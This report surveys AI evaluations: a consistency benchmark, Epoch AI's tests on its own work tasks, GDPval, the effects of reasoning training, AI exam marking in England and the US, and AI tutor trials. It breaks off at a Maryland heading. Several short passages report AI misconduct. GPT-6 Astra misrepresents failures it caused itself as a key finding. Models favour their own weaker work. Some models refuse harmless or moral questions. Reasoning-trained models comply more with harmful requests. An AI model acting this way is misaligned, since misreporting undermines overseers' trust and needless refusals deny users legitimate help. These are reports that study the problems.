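Agent tasks and graduate exams are hard, so some inconsistency is to be expected. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for it on easy questions. They wrote 544, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic. Eighteen models answered each question six times without tools, and the team used those answers to calculate how often four tries in a row would all be right.

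The strictest score requires four correct tries on each of the four versions, or 16 out of 16.

| Model | One try | All four tries at one question | All 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
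| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 85.8% on the strictest score. All five got at least one of the 16 tries right in every family, so a score that counted only the best try would have shown no difference between them.

These results also show that Gemini 4 Carbon's failures tended to recur on the same version of a question but had little tendency to spread to other versions in the same family. The model got all 16 tries right in 80.5% of families. If its errors had been random, the figure would have been about 49% (0.956¹⁶). If its results on the four versions had been unrelated to one another, the figure would have been 77.4%, only slightly below the actual one. Among the twelve best models, in most families with any failure, the model failed at least once on exactly one version and solved the other three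 every time.

The model often repeats a mistake when asked the same question in the same words. But its mistakes depend on a question's details rather than its topic, so teachers cannot rely on a list of topics to avoid. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the question had changed. Teachers make this sort of change when they adapt textbook problems.

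The team selected questions that models had got wrong, so the scores do not measure how often models fail in general. It kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. At least one model from a slightly larger panel also had to get each variant wrong, and reviewers required that a failure look absurd. Kelly and colleagues say that their questions are not a sample of everyday use. A model that fails 14% of these families probably fails a much smaller share of ordinary easy requests.

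The selection distorts the comparison between one try and sixteen less, since both scores come from the same questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so nobody chose the questions to defeat those models specifically. Newer models may still share weaknesses with the older ones on the panel.

People might do no better by the same standard. Four people tried each original question, and the team kept it only if at least three of them got it right. Individual answers were right 80.3% of the time on all the candidate questions and 90.8% of the time on those kept. Someone with a 90.8% chance of being right on each try, whose errors were independent, would get 16 out of 16 about 21% of the time. Nobody ran that experiment, and people would remember a question they had already seen. The study is still evidence that models make mistakes that look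 strange to people, but it does not show that models make more mistakes than people do.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. On question families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure. Longer reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. When the team reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A benefits office that uses a model to read scanned forms should therefore not expect longer reasoning to fix the model's reading errors.

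Small failure rates also lower scores more than one might expect under this kind of scoring. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its tries, on questions as harmless as the one about the mugs, and those refusals alone lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### Epoch's own work as a test

Correct answers to short questions don't show that a model can produce work an employer would accept. The research group Epoch AI tested for this ability by giving models its own staff's tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first large round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each of six models got roughly the information a new employee would have, with its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt without human help.

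Epoch then graded the output against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye consider a task ready to automate only when a model meets 100% of them. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these submissions if a person had handed it in.

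Meeting every requirement is hard for the same reason that scoring well on pass^k is hard, which is that the probabilities multiply. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each one 95% of the time, independently, it would meet all of them in only 36% of its attempts. Some requirements also matter more than others. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under test too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Lawsen had accused Apple's researchers of much the same mistake. A report with that error is useless however well it meets the other requirements, and a supervisor needs enough expertise to notice it.

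Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six newer models in November, and again none met its standard for employees on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer can't rely on a model to decide when its work is ready.

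In the November results, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor. That level is lower than the one Epoch expects of its staff, but many employers buy work of that quality and have someone finish it. Reporting only that "no model met the standard" leaves out a result these employers would count as a success.

Epoch's selection of tasks also biases the result towards failure. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once models can do it will keep showing failures on the tasks that remain. The October round was also small, and its eleven failures in eleven single attempts are compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 24% if the tasks were equally hard. The standard for acceptable work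 is that of one research organisation with particular tastes in charts, so a school or a benefits office would have to write its own.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied in Epoch's October round, but on "Humanity's First Exam" GPT-6 Astra got all 16 tries right in 83.4% of families and Fable 5.1 in only 49.7%. The exam tests whether a model gets a small thing right every time, while Epoch's tasks test judgement over a long piece of work. An employer choosing between them would need to know which ability the job requires.

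### Side-by-side comparison and "professional-level" work

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's on the same task, such as a sales brochure for a property or an assessment of images of a skin lesion, and judge which is better. In September 2025, they judged one model's work at least as good as the professional's on 47.6% of 220 tasks. OpenAI's own models had more than doubled their win rate in the previous fifteen months. The models tested are now several generations old, so current ones would probably score far higher.

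A win rate near 50% suggests professional-level work and Epoch's results suggest the opposite, but both can be right because they measure different things. A side-by-side comparison shows which of two pieces is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. If 30% of the professionals' work and 30% of the model's work were unusable, and the two were otherwise equally good, the model would win half the comparisons, but an employer who accepted its output unread would still get three bad pieces in ten. The strongest argument for GDPval's method is that the employer would have the same problem with the professionals' work, so a fixed standard can hold a model to a level that people don't reach either.

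The tasks also differ. A brochure is a defined product that someone has asked for, while much of Epoch's work starts with deciding which experiment would be informative. Mantell and Stewart found the models weakest on these open-ended tasks and best on coding and data analysis.

A second comparison with paid human work shows how much the choice of tasks matters. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's product is at least as good as the professional's paid work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent reached 2.5% when the index first appeared. A 2026 model therefore matched professionals on under a sixth of these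 projects, while a 2025 model did so on almost half of GDPval's tasks. Since the newer model has the lower score, the difference must come from the projects and how the judges assessed them.

Benchmark designers disagree about which occupations to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark concentrates on fields where they expect the best models to be worth their price, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government. That may be a good way to track the most advanced uses of AI, but GDPval's broader selection is more useful to a public agency.

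An employer who reads that a model does "professional-level" work needs to find out which professionals the testers compared it with, on which tasks, and how bad its work was when it lost. A model that narrowly loses half its comparisons poses different risks from one that loses a tenth of them by inventing a client's figures.

### Side effects of training for reasoning

All these tests measure whether a model does its task. Training that improves task performance can make the model worse at things the tests don't measure. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary models with versions of the same models trained to reason. It covers three kinds of training: imitation of written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger reasoning model.

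The reasoning versions were better at mathematics, and their accuracy on one standard set of problems was 70.8%, up from 49.8%. But the score for resisting harmful requests fell from 80% to 20%. The score for protecting personal data fell from 77.6% to 17.3%, even when the prompt included examples of refusing to disclose it. Models trained by imitation produced more toxic text, and explicitly telling them to avoid it hardly helped. With that instruction, their toxicity score was 40.9%, compared with 13.5% for the ordinary versions.

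That summary makes the damage look more uniform than it was. The figure for harmful requests comes from distilled models and the one for personal data from models trained by imitation, so the two losses may not have occurred in the same model. Models trained by imitation produced stereotypes less often than the ordinary versions when a prompt pushed for bias against a named group (19.9% against 26.6%), but more often when it pushed for bias without naming a group (6.9% against 1.8%). Reinforcement learning increased toxicity less than imitation did, but it made stereotyping worse.

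Some of the losses also reflect excessive caution more than bad values. On short questions about whether an action was wrong, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 25.7% after training by imitation, while refusals rose from 0.5% to 82.7%. A tutoring model with that fault would refuse to answer students' questions rather than give immoral answers. Kini and colleagues found that the deterioration was often worse when a model's answers had drifted further from those of its ordinary version, so developers can monitor this drift during training.

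The study does not show that every reasoning model has these problems, and developers can train models to avoid them. Buyers will often struggle to find out whether developers have done so. The survey by Kini and colleagues found that the technical reports for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered safety and bias but not toxicity or the protection of personal data. A school that replaces a tutoring model with a reasoning version should therefore repeat its earlier checks on privacy and refusals, even if the new version scores higher on every mathematics test.

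## AI marking of school exams in England and Massachusetts

Two large international tests, the GRE for graduate study and the TOEFL for English as a foreign language, used automated essay scores long before reasoning models existed, so testing specialists had already worked out what evidence is needed to support a machine's marks. In January 2026 Ofqual, which regulates exams and qualifications in England, published Williamson's working paper *Principles of AI use in marking*, which applies this older work to current AI. Williamson concludes that nobody has yet made a general case for AI marking in high-stakes exams, and describes what such a case would have to contain.

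### Ofqual's position

Exam boards in England may not use AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark. Ofqual, the exams regulator, announced this in 2024, and it applies to GCSEs and A levels, the main exams at 16 and 18. Ofqual's conditions require assessors to understand the marking criteria and apply them accurately and consistently, and Ofqual interprets this as requiring human judgement. Improving a model's accuracy would therefore not be enough to make it compliant as a sole marker.

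Ofqual encourages boards to explore using AI to check examiners' marks and sees a use for it in training examiners. Williamson accepts principled arguments for AI-generated marks in high-stakes exams, given the right safeguards. But the evidence for AI marking has to be specific to the qualification, its candidates and its question types. A board that wants a model to mark GCSE history essays would learn little from the model's success in marking adults' English tests.

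The paper's account of what AI can do is partly out of date, because many of the marking studies it relies on tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Its claim that no current system exercises academic judgement depends more on how it defines that term (thinking about another person's thinking) than on any measured error rate. Ofqual's demand for specific evidence doesn't depend on that definition and is the stronger part of its case.

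### The validity argument, step by step

Testing specialists treat validity as a chain of reasoning from a pupil's answers to a decision about the pupil, with evidence for each link. Williamson describes a five-link version for traditional exams and a related framework for automated marking. An exam board might want a model to mark, for example, a GCSE essay on why a war began.

The question has to draw out the ability the exam is meant to measure, which here is explaining causes. Replacing a human marker with a machine can weaken the link between question and ability even if the question stays the same, because pupils who know a machine will read their essays may write for the machine. A trial in which pupils expect a human reader can therefore give misleading results.

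The marks then have to reflect the quality of the answers. To check this, the board would measure how closely the model's marks match examiners' marks, and compare that with how closely two examiners' marks match each other. It would also need to find out what the model gives marks for. Ofqual's rules require a mark to take account of all the admissible evidence, and Williamson points out that a model might ignore the second half of an essay without anyone knowing. The board could test for this by replacing the second half with a much weaker one and checking whether the mark falls.

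The next question is whether the mark for this essay reflects how the pupil would perform on the rest of the syllabus. If the model's marks are sound, they should help to predict how examiners would mark the same pupil on a different paper. The board could then check whether the marks reflect wider ability in history by comparing them with other evidence, such as coursework. Finally, colleges and employers use the grade to make decisions, so the board has to ask whether the grade still supports those decisions and whether using the model has changed what schools teach.

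Agreement with examiners supports only part of this chain. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Markers would almost always agree on the scores, but the test reveals little about how well a child writes. Williamson distinguishes four things that a board might claim about a machine's marks: that they predict an examiner's marks, complement them, replicate them including their faults, or improve on them. A board that has only agreement figures can claim only the first, because a model that rewards length may also predict marks well.

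For a generative model, the board should also record the prompts, repeat the marking over time and check for differences between groups of pupils. It could compare the model's written reasons with experts' comments, although, as in hiring, those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its result.

### Four kinds of marking system

"AI marking" can refer to very different software. Ofqual's paper compares four kinds.

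| System | How it produces a mark | Can experts trace the mark? | Same answer, same mark? | Possible sources of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine | Combines measurements that its designers chose, such as range of vocabulary, using weights learned from human-marked answers | Yes | Yes | Human marks |
| Neural network trained for marking | Learns its own features from human-marked answers | No | Yes | Human marks |
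| Fine-tuned language model | Adapts an existing language model using human-marked answers | No | Not necessarily | Human marks and the model's original training data |
| Prompted generative model | Applies a mark scheme supplied in its prompt, sometimes with a few marked examples | No | Not necessarily | The model's original training data |

A reasoning model that a school uses off the shelf belongs in the last row. Such models are attractive in England because exam boards rarely reuse questions or try them out in advance, so they have no marked answers for training the other kinds of model. But a board would still need marked answers to check the model. Williamson cites researchers who want this check repeated for every exam but admit that the extra human marking would remove much of the saving.

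Most exam scripts in England are handwritten, so software has to transcribe them before marking. Language models that read handwriting sometimes "correct" apparent mistakes or replace a rare word with a common one. A pupil could then get credit for spelling that the software supplied. Any trial should start from scanned scripts, because transcription is part of the system being tested.

### What kappa measures and what it misses

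Markers can agree often just because most scripts deserve the same result. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an examiner and a model each pass 90 of 100 scripts. They both pass 85, both fail five and disagree on ten, so they agree on 90%. If each had passed 90% of scripts at random, they would both have passed 81% and both have failed 1%, and so agreed on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The low figure reflects a real problem, since the model passed five of the ten pupils whom the examiner failed. A program that passed every script would also agree with the examiner 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

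For marks on a longer scale, researchers usually report quadratic weighted kappa. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of six marks counts 36 times as much as a gap of one. To calculate it, researchers divide the average squared gap between the two sets of marks by the average squared gap they would expect if the marks were paired at random, then subtract the result from 1.

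Kappa has no universal pass mark. One industry standard requires the kappa between machine and human to be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans. *CRASE Essay Scoring Model Performance* (2023), by the American testing company ACT, applied this standard to the company's own engine, an older system. Of the 165 combinations of essay question and scoring criterion, 151 met the standard.

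An engine can meet this standard and still make serious mistakes. For example, essays might be marked out of seven, with human and machine marks having the same average and a standard deviation of 1.5. Pairing the marks at random would give an average squared gap of 2 × 1.5², or 4.5. If the engine agreed with people as well as they agree with one another, except that it gave 1.25% of the essays six marks too few, the average squared gap would rise by 0.0125 × 36, or 0.45. Kappa would fall by 0.45 / 4.5, or 0.10, which is the most the standard allows. In a state with 750,000 essays, the engine would have badly mis-scored more than 9,000.

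Bias against a small group is even harder to see. If the same engine gave one mark too few to every pupil in a group that made up 5% of candidates, kappa would fall by only about 0.01. To find the bias, the board would have to compare the average gap between machine and human marks across groups, first for all pupils and then for pupils whose work was of similar quality. Such bias also matters to public trust. Williamson quotes the assessment researcher Newton, who observes that people tolerate random marking errors more readily than systematic ones because systematic errors look like favouritism.

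### Current models on real student work

OPRAISE, a project hosted at the University of Cambridge, tested three models from early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) on 761 psychology essays by 125 undergraduates at three British universities. Examiners had already marked all the essays in the normal way. For *AI in University Assessment*, the researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the essays and chose the best for each model. They then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

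| University | Essays | Same degree class as the examiner | Average gap, out of 100 | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 marks | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 marks | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 marks | 0.33 |

At Cambridge, kappa was close to what the researchers would expect between two human markers. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models put nearly two-thirds of the essays in a different degree class from the examiner. The average gap was the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but kappa was lower at Nottingham, probably because marks there were closer together, which lowers kappa for the same size of error. The results may slightly overstate how well the models performed, since the final figures include the essays that the researchers used to choose the prompts.

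The differences between universities support Ofqual's demand for local evidence, but their cause is unclear because the courses, assignments and students all differed. The project did not compare students by race, sex or first language. Its volunteers were undergraduates, so its figures are only a rough guide to how the models would mark GCSEs.

The models also gave too many middling marks. On average, they scored an essay several points too low if the examiner had given it 75, and several points too high if the examiner had given it 50. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because the essays with the highest marks include some that the first marker happened to like more than most people would. The spread of the models' marks was between 47% and 82% of the spread of the examiners' marks. If 60% of the variation in human marks reflected real differences in quality, a marker who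 made no random errors would show about 77% of the human spread (√0.6). The absence of random errors could therefore explain a figure near 82%, but not one near 47%. Prompts designed to correct the problem did not remove it. A selective course that relied on such marks would find it harder to identify the best applicants.

The models tended to give higher marks to essays that were longer or had longer sentences, a wider vocabulary or more connecting words. These effects were small for the models and close to zero for the examiners. A pupil who learned English late might therefore lose marks in a history exam that is not supposed to test style.

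When the models marked 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Ofqual's warning that a generative model may give the same answer different marks applied much less to these models, at least with randomness in word choice set to its minimum. Marking again with the same model would correct few errors. A second model would also be a weak check, because the three models agreed with one another more than with the examiners.

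Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 in which language models scored essays, and found that most measures of agreement with people fell between 0.30 and 0.80. Because that range is so wide, the average is a poor predictor of how a model will do on a particular exam.

Jiao, Choi and Hua (2025), in *Exploring the Utilities of the Rationales from Large Language Models*, show that the marking method that is best on average can be worse for unusual scripts. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 explain what score each student essay from a 2012 competition deserved. Scores based on the essays themselves generally agreed better with human marks than scores based on the explanations. But the explanations were better for identifying essays that deserved zero, which were too rare to have much effect on overall agreement. The essays have been public for years, so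 the models may have seen them in training.

Evidence on differences between groups of pupils is scarcer and older. Williamson describes a 2024 study in which Johnson and Zhang asked GPT-4o to score essays without examples. The gap between its scores and human scores varied with the writer's predicted race or ethnicity. The model was also better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than at predicting the essay's score. Newer models may do better, but an exam board would have to test them on its own candidates to find out.

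### The Massachusetts scoring error

In the summer of 2025, an automated system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays in the MCAS, the Massachusetts state tests. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed in mid-July that some preliminary scores did not fit her pupils' essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. One score was off by one point, another by two, and the third rose from 0 to 6 out of 7. The state's contractor, Cognia, then had the affected essays rescored, and the state says the problem was resolved by early August, before families normally receive results.

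The state played down the error, saying it affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays across 145 districts is an average of nearly ten per district.

The Massachusetts system was an essay-scoring engine, not a chatbot or a reasoning model. The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education has people score thousands of essays, trains the engine on those scores and tests it on further human-scored essays. In grades 3 to 8 the engine scores the essays and people check about 10% of them, while in grade 10 every essay gets both a machine score and a human score. The case is therefore evidence about how a state runs automated marking, but not about how well current language models mark.

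The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (January 2019) describes a trial in which an automated scoring engine rescored nearly 400,000 answers from the state's 2018 tests. The engine met or exceeded the state's criteria on nearly all measures, and officials also looked at its results for different groups of pupils.

More trials on old essays would probably not have prevented the 2025 error, because they measure how well an engine marks when everything works. The state blamed a "temporary technical issue", which suggests that something broke while the engine was in use rather than that the engine had learned to mark badly. A full rehearsal, from pupils typing their answers to the production of score reports, might have exposed the fault, but only if it reproduced the conditions that triggered it.

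The 10% human check had a better chance of catching the errors. If people read a random tenth of the essays, their sample would have included about 140 of the 1,400 wrong scores. Among 75,000 checks, 140 errors would hardly have changed the average agreement. But someone who investigated every gap of, say, four marks or more might have spotted a pattern if enough of the errors were as large as the worst one in Lowell. The state could also run essays with known scores through the live system every day, and have a person read any normal-length essay that gets a zero.

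Teachers can't replace these checks, because they are likely to notice when a good writer gets a zero but not when an essay that deserved a five gets a four. They also have little reason to report a score that is too high.

### What New Jersey has done since

New Jersey introduced new state tests in spring 2026 and planned to have people score more of the writing. GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that a machine alone scored about 90% of essays in 2025. For the new tests, the contractor Cambium expected to send about 25% of responses to people, and the system would flag unusual and borderline ones. This engine isn't generative either, and was to be trained on human scores from practice tests. The president of the state's largest teachers' union wanted a person to reassess the writing of every pupil who failed. State officials would not comment on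 scoring problems elsewhere, so it is unclear whether the Massachusetts error influenced the plan.

In their presentation *2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Standard Setting*, state officials Schiff and Boczany (2026) blame the first year's late results on "extensive hand scoring" of the writing and on the work of setting new pass marks. The hand scoring may have been needed only once, because of the change of systems. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that New Hampshire had people score its essays for a year so that Cambium could train a new engine.

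New Jersey also added an automatic second reading to its high-school graduation test. The New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that another person reads the writing of any student who got the lowest possible score on both parts of the writing mark scheme and whose overall result is within two points of the pass mark of 450. This protects students who would narrowly fail because of a false zero, but not those who lose more than a few points to one. For example, a student who should have scored 455 but lost ten points to a false zero would get 445, and the rule would not apply.

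### Human error, delay and cost

Human marking also has serious faults. OPRAISE notes that two people marking the same essays often agree only moderately. In England, exam boards don't have the time or money to mark every script twice, so a second examiner usually sees a script only if the board selects it for a check or someone queries the result. An AI marker that made as many mistakes as an examiner would not necessarily make pupils worse off, as long as its mistakes did not mainly affect one group.

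Texas is a rough comparison: its scoring engine marks most written answers, and people review about a quarter. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports, citing the Texas Tribune, that schools challenged 64,489 reading scores in the spring of 2026 and that human reviewers raised more than 13,300 of them. The engine had given 58% of the raised scores, and people had given the other 42%, a larger proportion than their share of the marking would suggest.

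This doesn't prove that people mark worse than the engine, because schools choose which scores to challenge and people get the harder essays. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) found that the engine performed poorly on answers it scored with low confidence, which is why the state sends those to people. Selection also affects the figures that critics use. GovTech reports that about 44% of the 4,600 tests Dallas sent for rescoring in 2024 came back with higher scores. But the district had to pay $50 for every score that did not rise, so it had good reason to send only tests whose scores looked wrong.

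Slow marking is bad for pupils as well. New Jersey's pupils took the new tests in April and May. The state released their score reports on 18 September, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026). Pupils in Newark had gone back to school ten days earlier, and their families could expect the scores around 7 October, as Chalkbeat's *Newark’s delayed state test scores should reach families in October* (2026) reports. Districts complained that the wait would delay extra help for pupils who were behind, according to Chalkbeat's *Fewer than half of NJ third graders meet reading standards* (2026). The state has promised the 2027 results by 30 June.

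A general-purpose model may save less than it appears to. Prompting one takes little effort, but Williamson warns that collecting the evidence to justify its marks is slow and expensive. The investment makes most sense for a test with similar questions and candidates each year, such as an English-language test. Boards might also lose expertise, because many examiners are working teachers who use what they learn from marking in their classrooms.

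Some philosophers object that critics hold AI to a double standard, since nobody can inspect an examiner's reasoning either. Williamson replies, drawing on the philosopher Maclure, that institutions exist to correct the weaknesses of individual judgement. Exam boards train examiners, standardise their marking and monitor it. This is a good argument against replacing examiners with an unsupervised model, but a weaker one against using a model that a board monitors just as closely. Ofqual's current rules would still not let that model decide marks alone.

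Ofqual would prefer AI to be used for checking examiners, which keeps a person responsible for the mark. The examiner and the model mark the same script separately, and a large gap sends it to another examiner. The first examiner never sees the model's mark, so it can't influence theirs. The number of scripts re-marked depends on what counts as a large gap. If the OPRAISE universities had sent every essay on which the model and the examiner disagreed about the degree class to a second marker, Cambridge would have re-marked 37% of its essays and Manchester Metropolitan 65%. A board could set a wider gap to reduce re-marking, and also re-mark a random sample of scripts for comparison. If second examiners change the marks of flagged scripts no more often than those of randomly chosen ones, the model adds nothing to the check.

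## Three randomised trials of AI tutors

An exam board can test a model's marking by comparing its marks with an examiner's. Testing a model's teaching is less direct, because the result is what pupils can do afterwards. Reasoning models can solve school mathematics problems, but a tutor has to work out why a pupil went wrong and get the pupil to take the next step. If the model supplies the solution, the pupil may learn nothing. To show that a model can teach, a study therefore needs to find that pupils who used it do better, when they later work alone, than similar pupils who learned some other way.

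Finding similar pupils to compare is difficult because keen pupils tend to use a tutor more. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona whose schools had an AI tutor called Goblins. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less, but they may have been more motivated. A randomised trial assigns the tutor at random, so the groups should be about equally motivated.

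### What tutoring tests score

The quickest way to test a tutor is to grade its replies. A grader might check whether a reply responds to the pupil's mistake and gives a useful hint without giving the answer away. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI on a trial in Sierra Leone, describes a similar check in which a smaller Google model sorted Gemini's messages to pupils by type. It labelled 76.4% as asking a guiding question and 2.1% as giving a direct solution. But pupils shared tablets, so the team could not link conversations to test results, and the check does not show whether the guiding questions helped anyone learn.

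*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students, mostly aged 18 to 23, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and compares how much they improve on GRE material. The AI tutors plan the lesson, write practice problems and teach by text chat. Students learned about as much from them as from human tutors. This is a good result for recent models, but the students had all accepted an invitation to take part. Schools also need to know what happens when pupils can ignore the tutor.

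In an earlier trial in five British secondary schools, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), expert tutors checked every message a Google model drafted and rewrote it if necessary. The 165 pupils did at least as well with these messages as with human tutors alone. This result is evidence only for using a model under expert supervision.

### Effect sizes

Researchers usually report the result of a teaching trial as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 marks, an effect of 0.26 is about four marks, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of classmates. An effect of −0.37 would move the same pupil down to ahead of only about 36%.

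The effects were very different in three trials reported in 2026: the Sierra Leone trial, a Tennessee trial and the University of Maryland trial. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the Tennessee trial, which tested Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the Maryland trial.

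| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Gemini's Guided Learning feature | Khanmigo, inside Khan Academy's practice software | A study assistant built on GPT-4o |
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | About 2,500 pupils behind in mathematics, in 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| What chance decided | Which of 48 classes used the tutor | Which grades in each school used it | Which of 30 instructors' classes had it |
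| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Comparison group | Ordinary mathematics lessons | Ordinary remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the tutor |
| Outcome | A mathematics test from an outside company | The district's standard mathematics test | Final course grades |
| Effect size | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | −0.37 among sections of the same course |

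These figures cover everyone in the chosen classes, including students who never used the tutor.

Effect sizes from different trials are only roughly comparable because they depend on which pupils' scores are used to calculate the standard deviation. In the second year in Tennessee, the effect was 0.084 when Oreopoulos and Low used the scores of all pupils in the schools for this calculation, and 0.116 for the same gain when they used only those of the remedial pupils in the comparison group.

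Converting effects into months of learning can be even more misleading. The Sierra Leone report equates an effect of 0.26 with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The organisation that commissioned the Arizona study equated 0.11 with about three months, and at that rate 0.26 would be about seven months.

### Sierra Leone

Teachers used Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. They introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, then led a class discussion and summed up. They also wrote the pupils' opening prompts. Before random assignment, teachers in both groups had the same one-day training, so the training should not explain the gain.

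The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the benefit could be almost zero or very large. Pupils who started stronger gained more. If the reported trend is a straight line, a pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and a pupil one standard deviation below would gain only about 0.06. A school that bought the tutor to help weaker pupils catch up might therefore see the gap widen.

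Google DeepMind led the project and Fab AI led the evaluation, with support from the Gates Foundation and Google.org. Google had an interest in the result, but the teams registered their analysis plan in advance, and Oxford MeasurEd, the company that set the test, scored it without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

### Tennessee

The Tennessee pupils already attended daily remedial sessions in small groups. In the chosen grades, pupils spent these sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not supply answers.

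Pupils practised for about 30 minutes a week but seldom talked to the tutor. Although 96% messaged it at least once, the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

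Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gains mainly to structured practice. Each hour on the platform raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations, within the range an earlier study found for Khan Academy without its AI tutor, Khanmigo. That comparison is useful but not randomised, because no group in the trial had Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

The gain is also only just statistically significant, and one of the stricter methods gives a p-value of 0.051. The district's test sets each pupil's starting point on Khan Academy, so the practice may prepare pupils unusually well for that test. Results from the state test, which has no such link, are not yet available.

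Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers a figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of participation. Pupils left the remedial programme once they had caught up, so the lower figures include many who were no longer using the software. Khan's figure is a fair estimate of a full year's effect, which the lower figures don't measure, but it describes the whole programme and not the tutor. It would also be too high if pupils who left kept some benefit, because the calculation assumes they kept none.

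Khan says his organisation supplied data and advice on the platform but did not design or run the study. The Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab supported the research.

### Maryland

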